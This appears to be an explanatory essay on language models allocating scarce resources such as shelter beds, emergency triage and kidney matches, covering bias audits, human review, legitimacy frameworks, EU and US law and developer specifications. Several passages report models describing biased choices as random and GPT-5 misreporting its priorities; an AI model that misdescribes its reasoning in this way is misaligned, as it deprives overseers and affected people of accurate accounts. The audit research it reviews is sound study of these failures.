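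Ethnicity had very little effect. Removing the gender field reduced the women's share only to 54.1%, probably because the names remained. The order of the files in the prompt, though irrelevant, mattered slightly more than gender did. In the same experiment, the candidate whose file came first won 57.2% of the time. Operators can easily swap the order, so they have little excuse for leaving that bias in place.

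*KillBench* (2026), from White Circle, a company that sells AI safety products, used harsher scenarios. It had 15 models choose one of four people to save or to attack. The four differed in only one attribute, such as nationality, religion or brand of phone, so an even-handed model would pick each about 25% of the time. Across more than 1.35 million trials, every model's departure from that rate was statistically significant. With so many trials even tiny departures are significant, and the company has a commercial interest in finding problems. Still, some patterns are striking, such as models targeting people with no phone far more often than people with any phone.

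White Circle also found that models often described a choice as random even though they picked the same religion or nationality more than 40% of the time over hundreds of runs. An operator who wants a lottery therefore can't rely on a model's statement that it chose at random.

The third experiment, in *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), tested a milder form of scarcity. Five models played a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured requesters from the Global South, mostly because of income. They strongly preferred people from poor countries, but had little or no preference for the Global South when the requesters' countries were equally rich. Two small open models, Gemma and Llama, favoured the Global North regardless of income.

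### Whether forced choices create the preference

Before the main experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues gave each model one request at a time, and every model approved every request, whatever the country. The preferences appeared only when the researchers allowed a single winner. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 99% of White Circle's rescue scenarios when it could answer freely. In the newest kidney experiment, most models drew lots when they had the option. A critic can reasonably object that researchers rule out the sensible answers in these tests and then blame the model for choosing among the remaining ones.

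The objection has less force for rationing than for most uses of AI. A professor can email an article to everyone who asks, but a shelter with one bed can't approve three people. If the model refuses to choose, a caseworker has to decide or the shelter has to use some other rule. The shelter also still needs to know what the model will do when someone pushes it for an answer.

Using a model within ordinary software may make it less likely to refuse. Companies often require a model to fill in fixed fields so that another program can read the result. In this format, Claude Opus 4.5 refused none of the rescue scenarios, and GPT-5.2's refusals fell from 59% to 19%. But Mistral Large and Kimi K2.5 refused more often with fixed fields. An agency therefore can't assume that a model that refuses a request in a chat window will also refuse it in the agency's own system.

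The objection is stronger when it concerns the size of the effect. Suppose a model uses sex only to break exact ties, and always in favour of the woman. In a test with otherwise identical candidates, she would win every time. But if only 50 of 1,000 real comparisons are exact ties, the preference changes about 25 results, because the woman would have won half of the ties by chance. Such tests can therefore show the direction of a preference while greatly exaggerating its effect on a real queue.

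How much irrelevant details matter in practice depends on how many requesters are nearly tied around the cut-off, which could be many in a long queue for a few beds. The dispatch results fit this pattern, with almost no effect in clear cases and a noticeable one in doubtful cases. The audits that used triage scores are also harder to dismiss, because the models rated patients one at a time and could give both versions the same level.

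### When a detail is evidence of need

All these audits assume that the changed detail should make no difference. Lee, Shang and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 version that sex can sometimes justify a different triage decision, but they still assume it should not, because the guidelines for the severity index contain no explicit rules based on demographics.

A more general test is whether the detail changes the chance of whatever the priority rule counts, once the other facts are known. For a rule based on need, it is evidence if

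$$P(\text{need} \mid \text{other facts and the detail}) \neq P(\text{need} \mid \text{other facts})$$

A patient's sex is sometimes relevant to triage, but that doesn't make every use of it correct. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same symptoms, including a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 96.7% of young men and 6.7% of young women to the emergency room. GPT-5.4-mini sent 66.7% and 6.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 23.3% and 0%. Each figure comes from 30 runs. The difference disappeared at age 65.

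The models mostly diagnosed the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure in the skull linked to women of childbearing age. They considered a tumour or another growth for the men. Sex is evidence about the likely cause, but suppose the chance of something that needs emergency care is 20% for the woman and 50% for the man. If missing an emergency is five times as bad as a needless referral, the cut-off for referral is 17% and both should be referred. The models seem to have acted on the most likely diagnosis and ignored the less likely, more dangerous one.

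Wong concludes that triage systems should separate urgency from the odds of particular diagnoses. That probably goes too far, because those odds are part of what makes a case urgent. If the 20% and 50% estimates were right and the hospital had only one scanner free, it would have a medical reason to scan the man first, but no reason to send the woman home.

Income works in a similar way. A scientist in a poor country is less likely to have a library that pays for journals, so favouring that person for a paywalled article can be a judgment about need. Income is less obviously relevant to a CV. A country's average income is also a poor guide to one person's circumstances, since that person may work at a rich institute. The professor could ask whether the requester's library subscribes.

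The same fact can even raise priority in one setting and lower it in another. On the VI-SPDAT form, four or more recent contacts with emergency services earn a point towards housing. In the UT Southwestern experiment, frequent visits moved patients down the queue. Either use can make sense, because repeated visits may indicate a life in crisis or a complaint that has repeatedly turned out to be minor. But somebody should decide which interpretation applies, rather than leaving the model to pick one up from the tone of the notes.

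An institution may also refuse to use a detail that does predict need, because a detail can be predictive and still be unfair to use. If people with B's surname had a slightly higher risk on average, most shelters would still not want B's place in the queue to depend on that surname.

### Whether a reviewer would catch the errors

Many agencies will plan to have someone check the model's decisions. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulated such checks using GPT-4o-mini and a shortage of hospital beds. In one version, a single model call assessed the patient, allocated the bed and checked its own work. In the other, nine AI agents divided the job, with four assessing patients, three allocating beds and two reviewing the decisions.

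The patients came in pairs that differed in one attribute, such as nationality or phone brand. Outcomes were unequal in 6.9% of 1,152 pairs with a single agent and 6.1% of another 1,152 pairs with nine agents, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

Arslan counts every unequal outcome as bias, which is doubtful because some of the 6% may be due to chance. When beds are scarce, two equal patients may reach the front of the queue with only one bed left. Arslan included no fully identical pairs to measure how often outcomes differ by chance.

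The single agent flagged well under 1% of its own decisions under each of five policies, while separate reviewers flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy. With unlimited time, the reviewers checked every unequal pair and caught 81.6%. When they could handle only one review per time step, they checked 65.6% of the pairs and caught 56.2% of the total. Their accuracy on the pairs they checked was about the same, so they caught fewer because they didn't reach the rest.

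With the same capacity, the reviewers reached more of the unequal pairs when they started with decisions that denied a bed or whose explanation mentioned a protected attribute, instead of taking decisions as they came. The share they reached rose to 91.7%. The counts are small, apparently 21 of 32 pairs before the change and 22 of 24 after it. The increase in the share reached is statistically significant, but the increase in the share caught, from 56.2% to 79.2%, is not.

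It makes sense to start with denials, because the people denied are the ones with something to lose. Searching the models' explanations for bias is less reliable. When a model rates a young woman as less urgent, the explanation usually cites her likely diagnosis, and an explanation that describes the choice as random gives no reason at all. Each decision can look reasonable on its own, since the bias is visible only in comparison with how the model would have treated a man.

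Checking the agents one by one has the same weakness. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang, Wang and Yang in which five models, arranged in four kinds of team, triaged copies of 120 real emergency cases. In 57 of 60 runs, the team rated the version that described the patient as Black as more urgent, and the other three runs showed no difference. The shift was very consistent, but these counts don't measure its size. The researchers argue that a team can behave this way even when its members pass the usual checks on accuracy and group averages.

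A hospital's queue software could rate each real case twice, with the patient's sex swapped the second time, and pass the case to a person whenever the two ratings differ. This would find only the biases that somebody thought to test for, but it would use only computing time until a difference appeared.

The cases awaiting review form a second queue, and whoever orders it is rationing too. At the rates Young and Matthews measured, 200 patients would produce about 23 cases for review with Gemini and about 88 with Nemotron, with noise causing most of Nemotron's. If the nurse on duty has time for only 20, some rule must decide which 20, and the patients whose cases aren't reviewed will keep the place the model gave them.

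## Who should set the priorities

Someone has to write the rules for both queues, the one for beds and the one for cases awaiting review. A hospital may know that its model treats women and men alike and follows a stated cost ratio exactly, but somebody still has to set that ratio. That could be the institution that holds the resource, the people affected, lawmakers, or the company that built the model. All four already have some influence, so the dispute is mostly about who decides when they disagree, and who ends up deciding when the others state no preference.

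### The institution that holds the resource

Elster found in his work on local justice that institutions already make most of these choices, and there is a good case for letting them continue. A shelter's managers know their beds, their staff and the people asking for a place, and they have to face those they turn away. They can also change a bad rule within a week, while a legislature might need a year.

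Being in charge doesn't make someone's choices legitimate, though. In 1997 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a test of legitimacy called "accountability for reasonableness". *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* lists the test's four original conditions as relevance, publicity, appeals and enforcement.

All four concern the process rather than the result. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels (2000) argues that people in a pluralist society reasonably disagree about principles, such as how much priority the worst off should get. Some countries had set up national commissions to write principles for health care, but one critic found these principles too general and unclear to use. A fair process gives people who would have chosen different principles a reason to accept the same decision.

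Suppose a model's ranking denies B the last shelter bed. Publicity means B can learn the grounds for the decision, including the priority rule, the prompt, the model's version and the facts that counted. The model's explanation isn't enough, because a model can misreport its priorities, as GPT-5 did in the diagnosis experiment by Yamin and colleagues. The shelter therefore has to publish its rule and test whether the model's choices follow it. It can't meet the publicity condition if its supplier keeps the prompt secret.

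Relevance means that fair-minded people would accept the reasons as bearing on how to meet needs fairly. The danger of a night outside is such a reason, but B's name and the position of B's file in the prompt aren't. "The model ranked you second" isn't a reason. Greatest need and greatest benefit both meet this condition, so it narrows the choice of principle without settling it.

B needs to be able to appeal to a person who can correct the facts and consider objections to the rule. Running the model again is not an appeal, because the model may repeat its mistake or give B the bed by luck. The appeal also has to be quick, since the bed is for tonight. The shelter could hold one bed back until a staff member has heard the evening's appeals, at the risk of leaving it empty for a few hours. If B wins because the form lacked a question, the shelter should add that question for everyone.

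Enforcement requires someone with power over the shelter. The city that funds the beds could pay the shelter only if it hears appeals, and could order it to stop using the model. Without such pressure, a shelter can publish a good policy and ignore it when every bed is full.

Daniels allows institutions to work out their principles as they face real cases, provided that the reasoning is public. This suits a committee better than a model, because committee members can remember how they decided earlier cases. A model starts each new conversation without that reasoning unless somebody has recorded it and put it in the prompt.

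It is less clear whether a good process makes the outcome fair. Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, finds Daniels "remarkably unclear" about the standard of fairness that the process meets. Two shelters could satisfy all four conditions while one prioritizes need and the other benefit, and B would get a bed only at the first. Rid thinks the best interpretation is "constrained pure procedural justice", which roughly means that any outcome of a proper process is fair if it stays within certain limits. An obvious limit for a shelter is a ban on discrimination, which the shelter doesn't set for itself.

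Institutions may also not know their own priorities. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, spoke to housing officials in Los Angeles, where more than 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and 22,769 housing units had become available in a year. The officials agreed the existing system didn't match their goals, but had repeatedly struggled to express their values in a form usable in a policy.

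Choosing between two complete policies is easier than stating a weight for every goal. Vayanos and colleagues therefore show an official two policies that differ in fairness, efficiency and how easy they are to interpret, and ask which is better. Such surveys usually stop at about ten questions to avoid tiring people, so the method picks the questions that would most improve the final recommendation if the answers were as unhelpful as possible. The method can help an agency find out what its leaders want, but the people waiting for homes don't take part.

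### Learning priorities from the people affected

The people affected live with the results, and they know things that managers get wrong. Lee, Kusbit, Kahng and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends surplus food from shops to charities. Its staff assumed that volunteer drivers cared most about short trips, but some drivers gave the charities' needs equal weight.

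A dispatcher there could face more than 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of the charities were receiving 70% of the food. The researchers built a replacement rule from the choices of 23 participants, who were staff, charity workers, volunteers and donors. It works as follows:

1. The researchers chose eight facts that people had said should count, including travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation.
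2. Each participant chose between two imaginary charities 40 to 50 times. A program then gave each fact a weight, so that the weighted total was usually higher for the charity the person had picked.
3. Participants could also write a points score by hand. Of the 15 who completed this stage, ten thought the program's version represented them better and five preferred their own.
4. When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the eligible charities. A Borda count combines the rankings. With m charities, first place on a ranking earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and last place none.
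5. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

All but one participant thought some groups should have more voting power than others. On average, they gave the nonprofit's staff 46% of the votes, charities 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. To see how much these weights matter, suppose three charities, P, Q and R, could take a donation, and everyone within a group ranks them the same way.

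| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for P | Points for Q | Points for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | P, Q, R | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Charities | 24 | Q, P, R | 24 | 48 | 0 |
| Volunteers | 19 | P, Q, R | 38 | 19 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | Q, R, P | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | | 154 | 135 | 11 |

P gets the food. If each group had 25 votes, Q would win 150 to 125. So someone still has to decide how much each group's opinion counts before the vote.

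The researchers replayed 1,760 past donations with the new rule. The Gini index of inequality (0 to 100) fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42, compared with 32 under random allocation. Food went to poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The dispatchers' skewed allocation evidently wasn't necessary to keep trips short. The researchers attribute the skew partly to dispatchers remembering the charities they had used recently. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how the charities and drivers would have responded.

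How people were asked affected their answers. One staff member gave most weight to practical matters such as travel time when choosing between pairs, but to poverty and income when writing a rule. She kept the version based on her choices because it matched her daily work, although the rule appealed to her ideals. A shelter that surveys its clients will also have to choose how to ask them.

No one took part as a recipient of the food. The researchers left recipients out partly because they seldom knew where the food came from and the nonprofit had no contact details for them. Charity staff spoke for them instead. Nearly all the participants were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700. The equivalent for a shelter would be to have its managers, volunteers and funders vote, rather than letting B and C decide.

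### From survey answers to kidney matches

In kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors have the wrong blood or tissue type swap donors with each other. Software finds the swaps using priority weights. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) say that committees often set these weights in opaque and ad hoc ways. They tried to replace the committees' weights with the public's.

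Researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients ought to count. Age came up most often, with 80 responses in favour of counting it and 10 against, though the question had mentioned it as an example. Drinking and other health behaviour came next, followed by general health. Another 289 people then chose between eight kinds of patient, which Dickerson and colleagues later used to test language models.

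To turn these choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

where p is a patient's score. In their example, 100 people compare each pair among patients a, b and c. They choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59.

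In the real data, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1.000. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003. These scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, so they don't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second.

Partly for this reason, Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then searches the solutions with that many transplants for the one with the highest total score. It therefore always chooses a swap that saves three patients over one that saves two, regardless of who the patients are.

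Breaking ties with the weights had a large effect on who was matched. In simulations of five years of matching, about 61.7% of pairs found a match with or without the weights, but with them the most favoured kind of patient found one nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the weights with evenly spaced ones in the same order changed little, so their order matters more than their exact values.

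Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using these weights in a real exchange. They recruited the respondents online and gave patients, donors and surgeons no special role. Dickerson and colleagues later trained language models on similar choices. This has the same problem, and the weights are harder to read because they are inside the model.

### Whether a score captures how people decide

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted total can't represent. One participant thought it mattered whether a patient had any dependents, but not whether there were one or two. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it approached five years, when, as they understood it, the risk of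 dying on dialysis rises.

Someone might give up three expected years of life to favour a parent of one over a person without children, but not even one year to favour a parent of two over a parent of one. A linear score can't fit both preferences because it gives every extra dependent the same weight.

A score can also hide the reason for a preference. Some participants counted past drinking because it might predict how a patient would care for the kidney, and others because they thought the patient was to blame. Both groups might pick the lighter drinker in a survey. If the heavier drinker had stopped and had an equally good prognosis, only the second group would still have a reason to prefer the lighter drinker. A rule fitted to the survey answers couldn't distinguish between these two reasons.

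Four of the 20 interviewees changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. One had rejected weekly working hours as a factor, then used them as a sign of quality of life. It is hard to know which answer to count, though most people would probably prefer the one they had thought about longer.

This was a small study, and two of the three comparisons were ones on which earlier respondents had often changed their minds. It also didn't measure how often a simple score would predict the wrong choice, but the food study did. It fitted a model to each of 14 participants and tested it on 50 new pairs per person. The models predicted 83% of choices on average, ranging from 56% to 94%, and more complicated models did no better. So a linear score can often predict what a person will choose while misdescribing why. Such a score may be good enough for breaking ties,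 but it is a poor basis for explaining a denial to B.

Seventeen of the 20 people interviewed wanted AI used cautiously, with considerable human oversight. One worried that an AI would lack empathy, while another liked the idea of letting a computer do "the cold math" and not having to feel guilty.

A broader criticism is that surveys fix the options in advance. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), which examines an algorithm for assigning students, argues that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control. A person choosing between B and C can't say that the city should open another shelter, or that the shelter shouldn't use a model at all. People can say these things at public meetings, but those with the greatest need may be the least able to attend.

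### What the law decides

Lawmakers have a stronger public mandate than a shelter's board or a group of survey respondents. Their rules bind every institution, and a court can enforce them for someone the shelter would rather ignore. The main objection to relying on lawmakers is that legislation mostly sets limits and procedures, so someone else still has to decide the order of the queue.

The EU's AI Act, for example, classes some systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services or to grant them. The Act's introductory text mentions housing assistance, so a city shelter's model is probably covered, but one used by a charity acting on its own may not be. The high-risk list also includes systems that prioritize emergency calls or triage emergency patients, but not those that sort a software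 company's support tickets.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. The new date applies to suppliers and the organizations that use their systems, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Suppliers and organizations that use their systems must already take steps to help their staff understand the AI they work with.

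Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only postponed the problem. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. But for a person denied a bed, the delay means 16 more months without the new protections.

US homelessness policy goes further and names greatest need as a principle. Each community must also write down its priority factors and referral procedures, as Moon and Guha describe in their 2024 review. A community that openly preferred C to B because C would benefit more might therefore have to justify that choice. But communities choose their own tools and factors, so "need" can mean different things in neighbouring counties. Canada has similar requirements, and the tools vary there too. London, Ontario, uses AI to predict chronic homelessness, while Toronto uses a triage questionnaire.

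The US housing department's 2017 notice on these systems also barred communities from using assessment data to prioritize people by protected traits such as race, religion or sex. The ranking mainly concerns longer-term housing, and the notice treated emergency shelter separately because people in crisis should get in with as few barriers as possible.

A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act made hospitals and clinics that receive federal health funding responsible for discrimination through the tools they use to support care decisions, including AI and paper flowcharts. A language model that reads a whole medical record will nearly always see the patient's age and sex, so a hospital can hardly claim that its tool doesn't use them. One sensible way to look for an effect would be to compare the model's answers on pairs of cases that differ only in age or sex.

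| Law | What it asks of the priority rule | What it asks of the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | No set order of service. Suppliers must manage risks and check their data for bias. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. | Competence, training and the authority to override the system. The overseer must be able to stop it, and be aware that people tend to trust such systems too much. |
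| US homelessness requirements | Greatest need first, with a standard assessment and written factors. No priority by protected trait. | No duty specific to AI. Communities decide how staff use the tools. |
| US health care rule of 2024 | No discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. | Reasonable efforts by the hospital to find tools that use these traits and to reduce the risk. |

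The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision that seriously affects them. This comes close to Daniels's condition of publicity. However, a shelter could explain that its model favours people who will recover fastest, and the Act would not require it to favour anyone else.

### What developers tell their models

Developers can test a model on far more cases than any shelter could, and one correction reaches every customer. A charity with two staff members may serve its requesters better by relying on priorities carefully trained into a model than on a prompt it wrote in an afternoon. But nobody elected the developer, and it knows nothing about the beds available locally or what local charities have promised people.

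In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to treat an operator, a business that builds a service on the model, like a relatively trusted employer. Claude should follow an operator's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, but give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. A shelter's instruction to serve the oldest application first would easily meet this standard.

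Anthropic also sets limits that operators can't remove. One is that Claude should not help with clearly illegal actions against users, including illegal discrimination. A shelter's requesters are often not users in this sense, because a caseworker types the prompt and B appears only in a file. Claude is still supposed to care about the interests of such people, and the constitution lists fair treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups among the values to weigh. But B's protection depends more on the model's judgment than on a specific promise.

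OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds the service, then the user's. Under its fairness guidance, a model making decisions should consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant context and protected traits, and apply similar criteria to similar requests, unless a developer or user legitimately instructs otherwise.

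Neither document contains a rule for rationing. A model could treat everyone consistently, ignore their race and sex, and still choose either B for need or C for benefit. The advice to ignore protected traits also doesn't settle what to do when a patient's age or sex is medical evidence, as it sometimes is. Letting operators choose the principle is reasonable if they choose one. If a shelter writes only "choose who should get the bed", the model applies the default priority it learned in training.

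The developer may never have chosen that default either. For example, probably no one at Anthropic wanted Claude 3.5 Haiku to favour kidney patients with fewer dependents. Nobody sets the priorities when a hospital assumes the developer has already thought about them and the developer leaves them to the hospital.

### One model in many institutions

A model's default matters more when several programs share the model. Suppose three housing programs each turn away half of their applicants. If their caseworkers decide independently, a person who applies to all three has a one in eight chance of three refusals. If the programs share one model that always gives the same applicant the same answer, the chance is one in two.

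The real gap would be smaller, because a person can live in only one place, and the offers they turn down would go to others. But as long as there are fewer places than people, whoever the shared model ranks last will be last in every queue. With separate caseworkers, someone whom one office underrates has a fair chance at the next.

Consistency has advantages too. Requesters don't have to travel across town to find a sympathetic office, and an auditor who finds a bias in one program has probably found it in all three. A city could keep some of these benefits if the programs shared a model for reading files but each set its own priority rule, or if it reserved a few places for a lottery.

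Developers also replace their models, sometimes every few months, so a shelter that relies on the default may get a new policy on a date its board didn't choose. Before switching, the board could run last year's files through both versions and see who would have lost a bed.
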